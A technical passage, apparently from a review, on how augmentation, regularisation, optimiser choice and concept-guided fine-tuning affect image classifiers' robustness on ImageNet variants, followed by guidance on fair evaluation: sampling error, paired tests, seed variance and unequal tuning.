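Mixup with λ = 0.7 blends a goldfish image at 70% weight with a volcano image at 30%, and labels the result "70% goldfish, 30% volcano". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the two labels by the area each image covers.

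AugMix puts the same image through several random chains of simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing the number of colours. It averages the results with random weights wᵢ and blends them with the original image x:

x̃ = m·x + (1 − m)·Σ wᵢ·chainᵢ(x)

An extra loss term penalises differences between the network's predictions on the original and altered versions of an image. DeepAugment passes the image through a second, image-to-image network while distorting that network's weights and activations. The output has strange colours and textures, but the object usually keeps its shape. Stylised training goes further and replaces a photograph's textures with those of a painting.

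### Networks trained from scratch

In the survey for *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, changes meant to add robustness gave little or no consistent improvement on natural shifts. The ResNet-50 results show that success on computer-made corruptions (noise, blur, fog and so on) helps little on ImageNet-V2. The last column is in points.

| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | ImageNet | Average on corrupted images | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
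|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, four networks | 75.7–76.1% | 41.6–42.1% | −0.77 to +0.31 |
| Cutout | 77.1% | 43.8% | −0.65 |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 48.2% | −0.54 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 44.7% | −1.10 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.53 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | +0.73 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.08 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 74.6% | 47.9% | +0.55 |
| Stylised images only | 60.2% | 39.4% | +1.40 |

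Compared with the standard public ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6% to 58.3%. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 rose from −0.77 to −0.08 points, which is within the range of the four ordinary networks. DeepAugment alone scored slightly above that range, but this advantage may well be chance, because adding AugMix removed it.

Training only on stylised images gave the highest effective robustness in the table, but it lowered ID accuracy by 16 points and so made the network much worse on ImageNet-V2 too. CutMix had the lowest effective robustness, yet it raised ImageNet-V2 accuracy by more than two points, estimated at the usual rate of 1.1 points for each point of ID accuracy. Someone who needs a better classifier for ordinary photographs would still choose CutMix.

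Training for one kind of robustness may not produce another, even when the two are correlated. Among models with extra data or a robustness method, effective robustness to changes in brightness correlated at 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. But when Taori and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with altered brightness, its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was −0.28 points, compared with −0.36 for their ordinary ResNet-50.

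The survey's EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks in several sizes, are a better test of effects this small than single ResNet-50s because the same comparison repeats at each size. AutoAugment chooses image operations by automated search, and AdvProp adds adversarial images to training. The table again shows effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, in points.

| EfficientNet size | Plain | AutoAugment | AutoAugment and AdvProp |
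|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | −0.24 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| B2 | −0.39 | +0.17 | −0.25 |
| B3 | −0.48 | +0.17 | +0.29 |
| B4 | −0.64 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| B5 | +0.17 | +0.25 | +0.51 |

Both recipes beat plain training at all five sizes, by about half a point on average. Augmentation may therefore add a little effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, although all five comparisons use the same 10,000 test images and the same family of networks.

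On ImageNet-A, the survey found that robustness methods hardly changed the accuracy of ResNet-50 variants. The set consists of images that ResNet-50 gets wrong, which weakens this evidence. But the wider survey found almost no correlation (0.02) between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-A.

### Renditions and sketches

The main exception is ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues found that DeepAugment with AugMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on its renditions by 10.7 points. Taori and colleagues then tested the DeepAugment models on ImageNet-R and confirmed the gain, measuring 10.2 points of effective robustness for the ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger network trained the same way. They found no such benefit on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet.

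Among methods other than adversarial training, effective robustness to corruptions correlated with effective robustness on ImageNet-R (0.76), probably because both kinds of test change colour and texture but leave shape largely intact. DeepAugment does the same to the training images. Learning to ignore texture should help less on ImageNet-V2, which contains ordinary textures, and on ImageNet-A, where many photographs show objects in misleading surroundings.

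Adversarial training can also help with renditions, but the results vary. Hendrycks and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 4.7 points on ImageNet-R. In the survey, a network that combined adversarial training with layers that remove noise from the features gained 5.7 points of accuracy over its ordinary counterpart and had an effective robustness of 22.7 points. However, the survey's three networks from that project scored only 62% to 68% on ImageNet, which would rule them out for most uses. AdvProp avoids this loss of ImageNet accuracy. One AdvProp model reached 57.8% on ImageNet-R, the highest accuracy of any model without extra training data, with an effective robustness of 7.5 points.

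ImageNet-Sketch, which shares drawings with ImageNet-R, showed a broadly similar pattern, including gains from adversarial training.

### Stronger augmentation in fine-tuning

Augmentation has worked less well when fine-tuning starts from CLIP ViT-B/32. Wortsman and colleagues' soup experiment compared three strengths of augmentation. The strongest gave higher ID accuracy than the weakest, but average OOD accuracy hardly rose at the higher learning rate and fell at the lower one. Jang and colleagues' two recipes for Model Stock showed the same trade-off.

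One possible reason is that augmentation makes the ImageNet images harder to fit, so the weights keep changing for longer and the model loses more of what it learned in pre-training. Measuring how far the weights moved at each augmentation strength would test this. The averages do not show whether augmentation still helped on ImageNet-R, as it does when models are trained from scratch, while hurting performance on other test sets.

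### Label smoothing, dropout and flat minima

Label smoothing changes the target probabilities that the model learns to match. With K classes and smoothing strength ε, the correct class gets a target of 1 − ε + ε/K and every other class gets ε/K. For 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, these are 0.9001 and 0.0001. The loss is lowest when the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1. Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, which encourages extreme scores.

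BANG combines label smoothing with Mixup and interpolation, so its gain over WiSE-FT doesn't show that label smoothing alone makes a fine-tuned model more robust.

Dropout sets each feature to zero with probability p during training and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p, which keeps their expected total the same. At p = 0.9, the last layer receives only about one feature in ten at each step, so it cannot depend on any single feature and has to spread its weight over many. A network that starts from random weights would be hard to train this way, but a pre-trained one already has useful features. If Lin and colleagues are right that many varied spurious features do less harm than a few, heavy dropout should improve OOD accuracy in fine-tuning. This is a prediction from theory, which their experiments with averaged models do not test.

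Instead of the ordinary loss L(θ), sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises the worst loss within a distance r:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ + δ) ]

Each step of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights θ a distance r in the direction of the loss gradient g, to θ + r·g/‖g‖, where the loss is higher. It then computes a new gradient there and uses it to update the original weights θ. Computing two gradients per step instead of one roughly doubles the training compute.

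SAM reduced OOD accuracy in the CLIP experiments of Wortsman and colleagues, so Xu's description of flat regions as "proven to perform well under distribution shifts" does not hold as a general rule. SAM measures flatness on ImageNet's training images, and weights in a region that is flat for photographs can still classify sketches poorly.

### SGD or AdamW

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient g, while AdamW divides by the recent size of the gradient:

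SGD: θ ← θ − η·g

AdamW: θ ← θ − η·( m/(√v + ε) + λθ )

Here η is the learning rate, m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and λ sets the weight decay. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 0.1 and another of 0.001. SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 moves them by 0.0001 and 0.000001 per step, while AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001 moves both by about 0.00001, apart from weight decay. Compared with SGD, AdamW therefore changes weights with small gradients much more relative to the others, so the two optimisers' learning rates are not directly comparable.

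In ImageNet-RIB, fine-tuning with AdamW reduced robustness far less than fine-tuning with SGD, but AdamW's learning rate was also 100 times lower, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the optimiser. AdamW might even reduce robustness more than SGD, since it moved the weights much further in Falk and colleagues' small transformers.

A fair comparison of optimisers would require tuning the learning rate separately for each one and evaluating models at equal ID accuracy. Until someone reports such a test on the four ImageNet sets, we can infer little about a model's robustness from its optimiser unless we also know the learning rate.

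### Steering the model away from the background

If a classifier recognises hummingbirds by their feeders, a more direct remedy is to penalise it for using the feeder. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) applied this idea to four models already trained on ImageNet, three vision transformers and a convolutional network, using only 1,500 images (three from each of 500 classes).

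A language model, GPT-4o mini, first lists visible features of each class, such as a bird's wings and long beak. An image tool called Grounded-SAM, which has nothing to do with sharpness-aware minimisation, then finds those features in each image. Together they form a mask S, which can include helpful surroundings such as a branch. The method also computes a relevance map Φ, which shows on a scale from 0 to 1 how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction. The loss is

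0.8 · [ 0.5·L_in + 1.2·L_out ] + 0.2·L_class

L_in is the average of −ln Φ inside the mask, and L_out is the average of −ln(1 − Φ) outside it. A background patch with a relevance of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the sum that L_out averages, while one with a relevance of 0.2 adds 0.22. L_class rewards confidence in the class that the model already predicts. Elisha and colleagues describe this term as keeping the outputs consistent with the original model, but their formula uses only the current model's prediction.

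The table gives the average change across the four networks, in points, compared with the same networks before this training.

| Test set | Classes used in training | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.38 | +0.35 |
| ImageNet-V2 | +0.48 | +0.08 |
| ImageNet-R | +4.45 | +2.52 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +2.38 | +0.83 |
| ImageNet-A | +7.31 | +7.98 |
| ObjectNet | +6.06 | +6.49 |

The gains are largest on the two test sets whose photographs have difficult or unusual surroundings. On these sets, classes not used in the training gained just as much as those that were, which suggests that the networks learned to use backgrounds less in general. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the classes not used in the training gained much less, so the claim that both groups improve by comparable amounts holds only for some test sets.

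An ordinary network with the same increase in ID accuracy would also show part of the gain on ImageNet-A. In the survey by Taori and colleagues, each ID point above ResNet-50 came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A, so an increase of 0.35 points would add about three. This rough conversion leaves four or five points that higher ID accuracy does not explain.

Most of the benefit on ImageNet-A comes from separating the object from its background, not from the detailed concepts. When Elisha and colleagues replaced the concept masks with plain outlines of the whole object, a ViT-B's gain fell from 10.0 points to 8.0. But the outlines lowered ID accuracy by 1.3 points, while the concept masks raised it by 1.0.

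Removing the background term from the loss lowered the ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1% to 19.1%, while removing the concept term left it at 24.1%. On ImageNet-R, where backgrounds are often plain, the concept term mattered more.

The size of these gains is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. After the training, the ViT-B scores 48.5% on ImageNet-R in the main results but 36.7% and 36.3% in two later tables. All four networks also finish with almost the same accuracy in the main results (27.7–27.9% on ImageNet-A and 48.3–48.5% on ImageNet-R), but they differ by up to ten points on ImageNet-A in the results by class. A different way of restricting the classes might explain the higher scores, but not why such different networks score almost the same. The direction of the effect is more credible than any single number because it is the same in every table.

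### Consistency across the test sets

The next table lists the changes that have been compared with a matched baseline. All figures are in points, and a dash marks a missing figure. The last column is the average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. ED is Zhang and colleagues' penalty on complicated outputs, which also does not refer to the pre-trained model.

| Change | ImageNet | V2 | V2, effective robustness | R | Sketch | A | Average of five |
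|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From scratch** | | | | | | | |
| DeepAugment with AugMix, ResNet-50 | −0.3 | about +0.3 | +0.7 | +10.7 | – | little change | – |
| Penalty on local patches, AlexNet | – | – | – | – | +1.0 | – | – |
| **Fine-tuned** | | | | | | | |
| Strong instead of weak augmentation, CLIP ViT-B/32, lower learning rate | +2.1 | – | – | – | – | – | −1.4 |
| SAM, CLIP ViT-B/32 | +0.4 | – | – | – | – | – | −1.3 |
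| ED, CLIP ViT-B/16 | +0.8 | +1.2 | about +0.2 | +1.0 | +2.1 | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Concept guidance, classes used in training | +0.4 | +0.5 | about +0.1 | +4.5 | +2.4 | +7.3 | +4.1 |
| Concept guidance, other classes | +0.4 | +0.1 | about −0.3 | +2.5 | +0.8 | +8.0 | +3.6 |

The estimates for ImageNet-V2 assume that accuracy there rises by the usual 1.1 points for each point of ID accuracy. Only ED and concept guidance have results on all four sets, and on average both improve accuracy on every set. However, concept guidance lowers ImageNet-V2 accuracy by 0.12 points for each of two networks on classes outside the training set.

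None of the changes produces a clear gain in effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The largest gain, 0.7 points for DeepAugment with AugMix, is smaller than the difference between ordinary ResNet-50s. On the other test sets, the gains depend on what the method changes. Altering textures and colours helps on renditions such as those in ImageNet-R but hardly on ImageNet-A, while discouraging the use of backgrounds helps most on ImageNet-A. Testing only on ImageNet-R or only on ImageNet-A can therefore make either method look like a general solution.

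ED gives the most consistent results, but its gains are modest, and the fine-tuned model is still far less accurate than pre-trained CLIP on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The concept guidance results here do not allow the same comparison, because the networks were already trained on ImageNet and any robustness lost in that training was lost before the comparison began.

### Small ImageNet gains among self-supervised models

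Many training changes are known for gains of a point or less on ImageNet. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, tested whether such gains carry over to other test sets. They compared twelve ResNet-50s from different self-supervised methods, which learn features from images without labels. All twelve are linear probes, not fully fine-tuned models. The table shows six of them.

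| Self-supervised method | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1% | 61.4% | 18.9% | 19.2% | 2.3% |
| SwAV | 75.0% | 61.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 2.4% |
| MoCo | 74.4% | 61.1% | 24.4% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| BYOL | 73.1% | 59.7% | 20.6% | 21.4% | 1.6% |
| OBoW | 72.8% | 59.8% | 18.9% | 19.7% | 3.3% |
| SimCLR | 67.5% | 52.8% | 15.1% | 15.2% | 1.1% |

Across all twelve, ID accuracy correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNet-V2 but only at about 0.6 with accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. DINO was 0.7 points more accurate than MoCo on ImageNet, but 5.5 points less accurate on ImageNet-R and 6.9 points less accurate on ImageNet-Sketch. Ozbulak and colleagues found no link between the broad type of self-supervised method and performance on the variants.

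A correlation of 0.6 from twelve models is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.87. It also depends heavily on the weaker models. Among the seven best, whose ID accuracies lie within 2.3 points of one another, ID accuracy still has a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but its correlation with accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch is close to zero. A one-point lead on ImageNet therefore helps predict which model will do better on new photographs of the same kind, but is almost no help for drawings or other renditions.

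The ImageNet-A results deserve less weight. OBoW ranks first with only 3.3% accuracy, and all twelve networks share the architecture that Hendrycks and colleagues used to select the images. DINO's half-point lead over MoCo is a difference of fewer than 40 of the 7,500 photographs.

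## Choosing, testing and reporting a gain

Buades and Lisani merge the same three checkpoints, changing only the images that guide the merging. With one choice of images, the merged model beats Model Stock by three points on shifted images, and with another it trails by more than a point. Similar choices come up at every stage from tuning to the final table, and each can make a method look better than it is.

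### A search guided by shifted images

Buades and Lisani's method, barycentric anchored search (BAS), looks for a good mixture of the pre-trained weights θ₀ and two fine-tuned models. It starts with three candidates, the two models and their plain average. From each candidate θᵢ it tries eight steps along the line through the pre-trained weights:

θᵢ + λ(θ₀ − θᵢ), with λ = ±0.2, ±0.4, ±0.6 and ±0.8

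A positive λ moves towards the pre-trained weights, like WiSE-FT with α = 1 − λ, and a negative λ moves further away. A step replaces the candidate if it raises accuracy on a set of selection images. The search then adds the average of the three candidates as a fourth, repeats the procedure with steps of 0.01 to 0.04, and keeps the candidate with the highest accuracy. In total, it tests about 60 sets of weights without any training.

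The selection images came from either about 2% of ImageNet's training images or a random fifth of one shifted set (1,500 images for ImageNet-A). Buades and Lisani tested only on the other four fifths.

| Images that guided the search | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Average of A, R and Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.5% | 30.6% | 65.5% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 76.4% | 35.7% | 71.5% | 48.3% | 51.8% |
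| ImageNet-R | 71.3% | 35.8% | 71.5% | 46.8% | 51.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 77.2% | 35.7% | 71.3% | 48.7% | 51.9% |
| None (Model Stock) | 79.7% | 32.4% | 67.1% | 47.1% | 48.9% |

Guiding the search by ImageNet-A instead of ImageNet raises the shifted average by 4.3 points and lowers ID accuracy by 3.1.

This is legitimate adaptation if researchers declare it, as Buades and Lisani do. Someone who needs to classify difficult photographs and can label 1,500 of them should use those labels. The benefit carries over to other shifts, since the search guided by ImageNet-A also gained six points on ImageNet-R. This is probably because the search favoured settings that keep more of the pre-trained weights, and doing so helps on all three sets.

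The comparison with Model Stock is still unfair, because BAS had 1,500 labelled images of the kind it was tested on and Model Stock had none. Any method that can move between the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights would gain from such images. The obvious comparison is with WiSE-FT, with α chosen on the same images, but Buades and Lisani do not report it. When BAS uses ImageNet images for its search instead, it is less accurate than Model Stock on all four test sets.

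Selecting only for accuracy on a shifted test set can also lower ID accuracy. The search guided only by ImageNet-R gave five points less ID accuracy than the one guided by ImageNet-A, but no more accuracy on ImageNet-R. A rule that excludes candidates more than, say, one point below the best ID accuracy would have prevented the five-point loss.

### When to call a result an oracle result

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied models trained on several kinds of image and tested on a new kind. They use the term "oracle" selection for choosing settings with images from the test distribution, even if the final test uses different images. Buades and Lisani reject that word for their own protocol because their selection and test images do not overlap. Using separate images prevents overfitting to particular test images, but the choice still relies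 on knowledge of the shift, which a user without such images would not have.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label results as oracle results if they used the test distribution to choose settings, and not to compare them with baselines tuned without that access. They also ask researchers to limit access to the test distribution. They allowed themselves 20 evaluations on it per method, one for each combination of settings, with no early stopping. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

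Choosing a model with access to the test environment can have a large effect on the measured gain. In *Colored MNIST*, the digits' colour predicts the label in training but misleads at test time. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most gains from special methods on this set vanish without that access. Starting MonoSoup from the checkpoint with the highest OOD accuracy is the same kind of oracle choice.

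Selecting on ordinary ImageNet images is the safe default, though it may not find the most robust model. More complex rules that use only the training distributions have not yet been shown to help. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, kept the 16 settings with the best ordinary validation accuracy, then chose the one that performed best and most evenly when each training domain was left out in turn. The rules Zaveri evaluated did not produce reliable gains on new domains, although Zaveri does not claim that such rules fail in general. Zaveri recommends testing a selection rule on datasets that were not used to develop it. The same advice applies to defaults such as α = 0.5, because the evidence for them comes mainly from the five usual shifted sets.

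### Choosing a soup with a few labelled images

A user may be able to label far fewer than 1,500 images. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) mixed the weights of four vision transformers that shared a starting point. Three had each learned to withstand a different kind of small adversarial change, and the fourth was fine-tuned on ordinary images. Each model's share of the soup ranged from −0.4 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2, and the shares added up to 1, which gave 460 possible soups. A negative share moves the soup away from that model.

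They chose among these soups with 1,000 labelled images from each of eight test sets. AdvProp serves as a comparison in the table.

| Model | V2 | R | Sketch | A | Conflict Stimuli | Average of all eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvProp | 73.2% | 53.0% | 39.3% | 34.8% | 39.0% | 60.1% |
| One soup for all sets | 72.0% | 53.8% | 39.8% | 34.3% | 38.5% | 59.5% |
| A separate soup for each set | 72.0% | 56.4% | 40.7% | 38.3% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

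No single model achieved the 64.2%, which Croce and colleagues print in brackets. Users who know which kind of image to expect can pick the matching soup, but those who face a mixture of all eight kinds get 59.5%, slightly less than with AdvProp.

Three quarters of the gap between the two soup averages comes from Conflict Stimuli, whose pictures combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. On V2, R, Sketch and A, separate soups raise the average by only 1.8 points, and V2 gains nothing. Conflict Stimuli has only 1,280 images, and Croce and colleagues used all of them both to choose the soup and to score it. This reuse could explain a gain of one point, but not a gain of 28.

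Croce and colleagues also tested how few images are enough to choose a soup. They drew between 10 and 500 at random, picked the best soup on those, and measured its accuracy on 500 others, repeating each draw 50 times. Beyond about 100 images, accuracy was high and varied little. A fair comparison with another method would give that method the same 100 images, either to choose its settings or for further training.

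### Sampling error

Even with fair selection, a small gain may be down to which pictures happen to be in the test set. If a model classifies a share p of n pictures correctly, the 95% margin is

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

The table uses accuracies typical of a well fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 and the image counts from Ozbulak and colleagues.

| Test set | Images | Typical accuracy | 95% margin in points |
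|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 83% | 0.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 74% | 0.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 78% | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 53% | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 53% | 1.1 |

The margin for the average of the four shifted sets is a quarter of the square root of the sum of their squared margins, or 0.39 points. ImageNet-A contributes about half of the variance. The difference between two models has a margin √2 times as large, 0.55 points, if we treat their results as independent. The true margin is probably a little wider because ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch share drawings and ImageNet-Sketch contains mirrored copies.

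SAE-FT's 0.2-point lead over WiSE-FT is well inside that margin. However, the calculation assumes a separate random sample of pictures for each model, but both were tested on the same ones. If a sample contains many hard pictures, both scores fall and the difference hardly changes.

### A paired test

A paired test compares the models image by image. The AlexNet experiment on ImageNet-Sketch, which used a penalty to discourage reliance on small local patches, provides the counts needed for this test.

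| Number of images | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 5,025 | 1,098 |
| Old network wrong | 1,617 | 43,149 |

Images that both networks get right, or both get wrong, have no effect on the difference. If b is the number that only the new network gets right and c the number that only the old one does, the gain and its 95% margin are

gain = (b − c)/n  and  margin = 1.96 · √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

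Here the gain is 519/50,889, or 1.02 points, and the margin is 0.20 points, so the interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2. Treating the two scores as independent would raise the margin to 0.41 points.

How much a paired test helps depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. If that happens on a share d of the images in every set, the margin for the four-set average is

1.96 · ¼ · √( d · (1/10,000 + 1/30,000 + 1/50,889 + 1/7,500) )

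This gives 0.20 points for d = 6% and 0.26 for d = 10%. A lead of 0.2 points is therefore distinguishable from zero only if the models differ on fewer than about 6% of the images. The two accuracies alone don't show how often the models differ, so authors should publish each model's prediction for every image.

### Variation between training runs

A paired test compares two particular sets of weights. It can show that one network is better than another on a certain kind of image, but training both again might reverse their order. Researchers measure this variation by repeating the training with different random seeds.

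*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with identical settings. It estimates how much their accuracies would vary on an unlimited supply of test images, which removes the sampling error of the test set. The estimated standard deviation was 0.03 points on ImageNet, 0.07 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.26 on ImageNet-Sketch. Robustness claims therefore need more seeds than claims about in-distribution accuracy, at least for drawings. The paper does not explain why the variation is larger on strongly shifted sets.

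Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch has a standard deviation of 0.26 points across runs of the same recipe, so two runs typically differ by about 0.36 points. This is more than the paired margin of 0.20 points in the AlexNet example. A paired test can therefore correctly find a significant difference between two networks trained with the same method, but that difference should not be attributed to the method.

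Accuracy still varies with the random seed when training starts from pre-trained weights. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) fine-tuned pre-trained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points in ID accuracy, with a gap of about half a point between the best and worst seeds. All runs started from the same weights except in the last layer. Reporting only the best seed could create a gain as large as many published ones.

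Papers often report three seeds, which is better than one but still gives wide intervals. If we train both methods with the same seeds and the per-seed differences have standard deviation s, the 95% margin for the mean difference is 2.48·s with three seeds, 1.24·s with five and 0.72·s with ten. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), one variant averaged 85.27% on ImageNet-R over three seeds and another averaged 85.17%. The difference was 0.10 points, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.82, so three seeds were too few to tell whether the variants differ.

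Large gains can remain clear after accounting for variation between seeds. Zhang and colleagues report that their simplicity penalty, ED, raised a CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 36.63% to 39.81%. The standard deviations over three seeds were 0.11 without the penalty and 0.66 with it. A t-test that allows for unequal spreads gives a confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 4.8 points for the gain, so the gain is very likely real, but its size is uncertain.

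### Unequal tuning

Trying more settings raises the best score even if all the settings are equally good. If the scores of k trials vary at random with standard deviation s, the best is on average about 1.2·s above the mean for five trials, 1.5·s for ten and 1.9·s for twenty. With s = 0.3 points, a method with twenty trials gains almost 0.6 points over a baseline with one. The full gain appears when the best trial is chosen by the same score that is reported. Choosing on separate images reduces this effect, but a larger search can still find better settings.

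Morelli and colleagues list results for six strengths of SAE-FT's penalty. The four-set average rises from 64.3% at the weakest to 64.7% at the strongest, a difference twice as large as SAE-FT's lead over WiSE-FT. They did not pick the strength with the highest average, which counts in their favour. However, they say only that they searched for a balance between the penalties, so it is unclear which images they used to choose the strength. WiSE-FT used a fixed α of 0.5 in the comparison with SAE-FT.

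A fair comparison gives every method the same budget for searching over settings. In DomainBed, the test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built, every method gets 20 random combinations of settings for each test environment. Because one method might beat another only through a lucky search, they ran the whole study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits each time. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

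Under these conditions, plain training did as well as methods designed for robustness. It also beat the best earlier results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite, by 1.2 points on PACS, 1.5 on VLCS and 2.0 on Office-Home. However, they used ResNet-50, while most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18, so better tuning may not be the only reason for the lead. The comparison within DomainBed is stronger evidence because all methods used the same networks.

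### Baselines copied from earlier papers

Training every competing method takes a lot of compute, so researchers often copy results from other papers. Morelli and colleagues say they did this for every competing method in their main ImageNet comparison, including StarFT, a fine-tuning method meant to stop a model from relying on misleading cues.

On ImageNet-A, SAE-FT scores 8 points higher than the copied result for plain fine-tuning, but 16 points higher than the plain model that Zhang and colleagues trained. Neither baseline was trained in Morelli and colleagues' own set-up. Copied results also lack predictions for each image, so a paired test is impossible, and they often lack a spread over seeds. In the main ImageNet table of the SAE-FT paper, only SAE-FT's results include that spread.

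A better comparison in the same paper is with three simpler penalties on feature changes that Morelli and colleagues tested themselves. SAE-FT scores only 0.1 to 0.3 points higher than these on the four-set average.

At a minimum, authors should rerun plain fine-tuning and the strongest rival method, and put results copied from other papers in a separate part of the table. If they have compute for only one rival, WiSE-FT is a good choice because it needs no training beyond the plain fine-tuned model.

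### Averages that hide opposite changes

In the SAE-FT paper, plain fine-tuning lowers ViT-B/16's average accuracy across four test sets only from 59.5% to 59.1%, but accuracy on the individual sets changes much more.

| Change in points | V2 | R | Sketch | A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning against the pre-trained model | +9.8 | −6.4 | +0.8 | −5.5 | −0.3 |
| StarFT against WiSE-FT | +1.0 | −1.0 | −1.4 | +1.5 | 0.0 |

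Most of the gain on ImageNet-V2 reflects higher ID accuracy, and without that test set the average would fall by 3.7 points. An author can make fine-tuning look harmless or damaging by including or leaving out one test set. StarFT and WiSE-FT have the same average, but WiSE-FT is the better choice for drawings, and StarFT might be better for difficult photographs.

The method of averaging can also change which model ranks first. Ozbulak and colleagues ranked their twelve self-supervised models in two ways over five ImageNet variants, including ImageNet-ReaL. When they weighted each set by its number of images, MoCo came first and OBoW seventh. When they used the geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five accuracies, OBoW came first. The geometric mean responds to relative differences, so OBoW's 3.3% on ImageNet-A, against 1.8% for MoCo, raised its mean by 13% relative to MoCo's.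 An average can be a useful summary, but a paper that reports one should name the sets and weights and print each score beside it.

### Different classes and text prompts

Scores also depend on which classes the model may choose from and, for models that start from text descriptions, on the wording.

Two papers that use the same pre-trained weights should report the same zero-shot accuracy, measured before any fine-tuning, so any difference must come from the evaluation. On iWildCam, Morelli and colleagues report zero-shot F1 scores of 8.7 ID and 11.0 OOD for CLIP ViT-B/16, while Aminbeidokhti and colleagues report 11.5 and 12.7. Fine-tuned results from these two papers are therefore not directly comparable. For CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-R, Buades and Lisani report 67.7%, and Chopra and colleagues report 68.8%. Buades and Lisani left out a random fifth of the images, but that should account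 for no more than about 0.3 points of the difference.

If the zero-shot scores in the two tables agree on every test set, the evaluations are probably the same. If they differ by a point, the other scores in the tables might also differ by about that much because of how the models were evaluated. Publishing the class lists and text prompts would let others find the reason.

### Comparisons at unequal ID accuracy

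Many methods have a setting that trades ID accuracy for OOD accuracy, such as α in WiSE-FT or the strength of the penalty in SAE-FT. With the strongest penalty that Morelli and colleagues list, ID accuracy was 0.7 points lower than with the weakest, and the four-set average was 0.4 points higher. A new method that makes the same trade is no better than WiSE-FT with a different α.

Interpolating between each model's fine-tuned and pre-trained weights, then comparing the results at equal in-distribution accuracy, avoids this problem without a fitted baseline. It takes only the time needed to run the tests.

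### A protocol, applied to an invented claim

Suppose a paper presents a new penalty for fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 and claims that it raises average accuracy on V2, R, Sketch and A by 2.9 points, from 58.0% to 60.9%. The authors copied the 58.0% baseline from an earlier paper. They trained with twelve penalty strengths, one seed each, and kept the strength with the highest average accuracy on the shifted sets. All numbers here are hypothetical.

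1. **Fix the selection data.** Before training, the authors should decide which images will choose every setting. Here they hold out 2% of ImageNet's training images. The strength that does best on those gives 60.3% on the shifted sets, so the gain falls to 2.3 points.
2. **Match the tuning budget.** Plain fine-tuning also gets twelve trials, with different learning rates and training lengths. It uses the same code, class lists and text prompts as the new method. It reaches 59.1%, which leaves a gain of 1.2 points.
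3. **Run several seeds.** With five seeds for each method, the gains are 0.6, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 points. Their mean is 1.1, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.5.
4. **Report every set.** The gains are 1.2 points on V2, 0.2 on R, 0.3 on Sketch and 2.7 on A. ID accuracy also rises by 0.9 points, which would normally bring about one point on V2, so almost nothing on that set is extra robustness.
5. **Plot the curve over α.** The authors interpolate all ten models with the pre-trained weights and plot ID accuracy against accuracy on each shifted set. At an ID accuracy of 81.5%, the plain models average 63.6% on the four sets and the new ones 64.0%.
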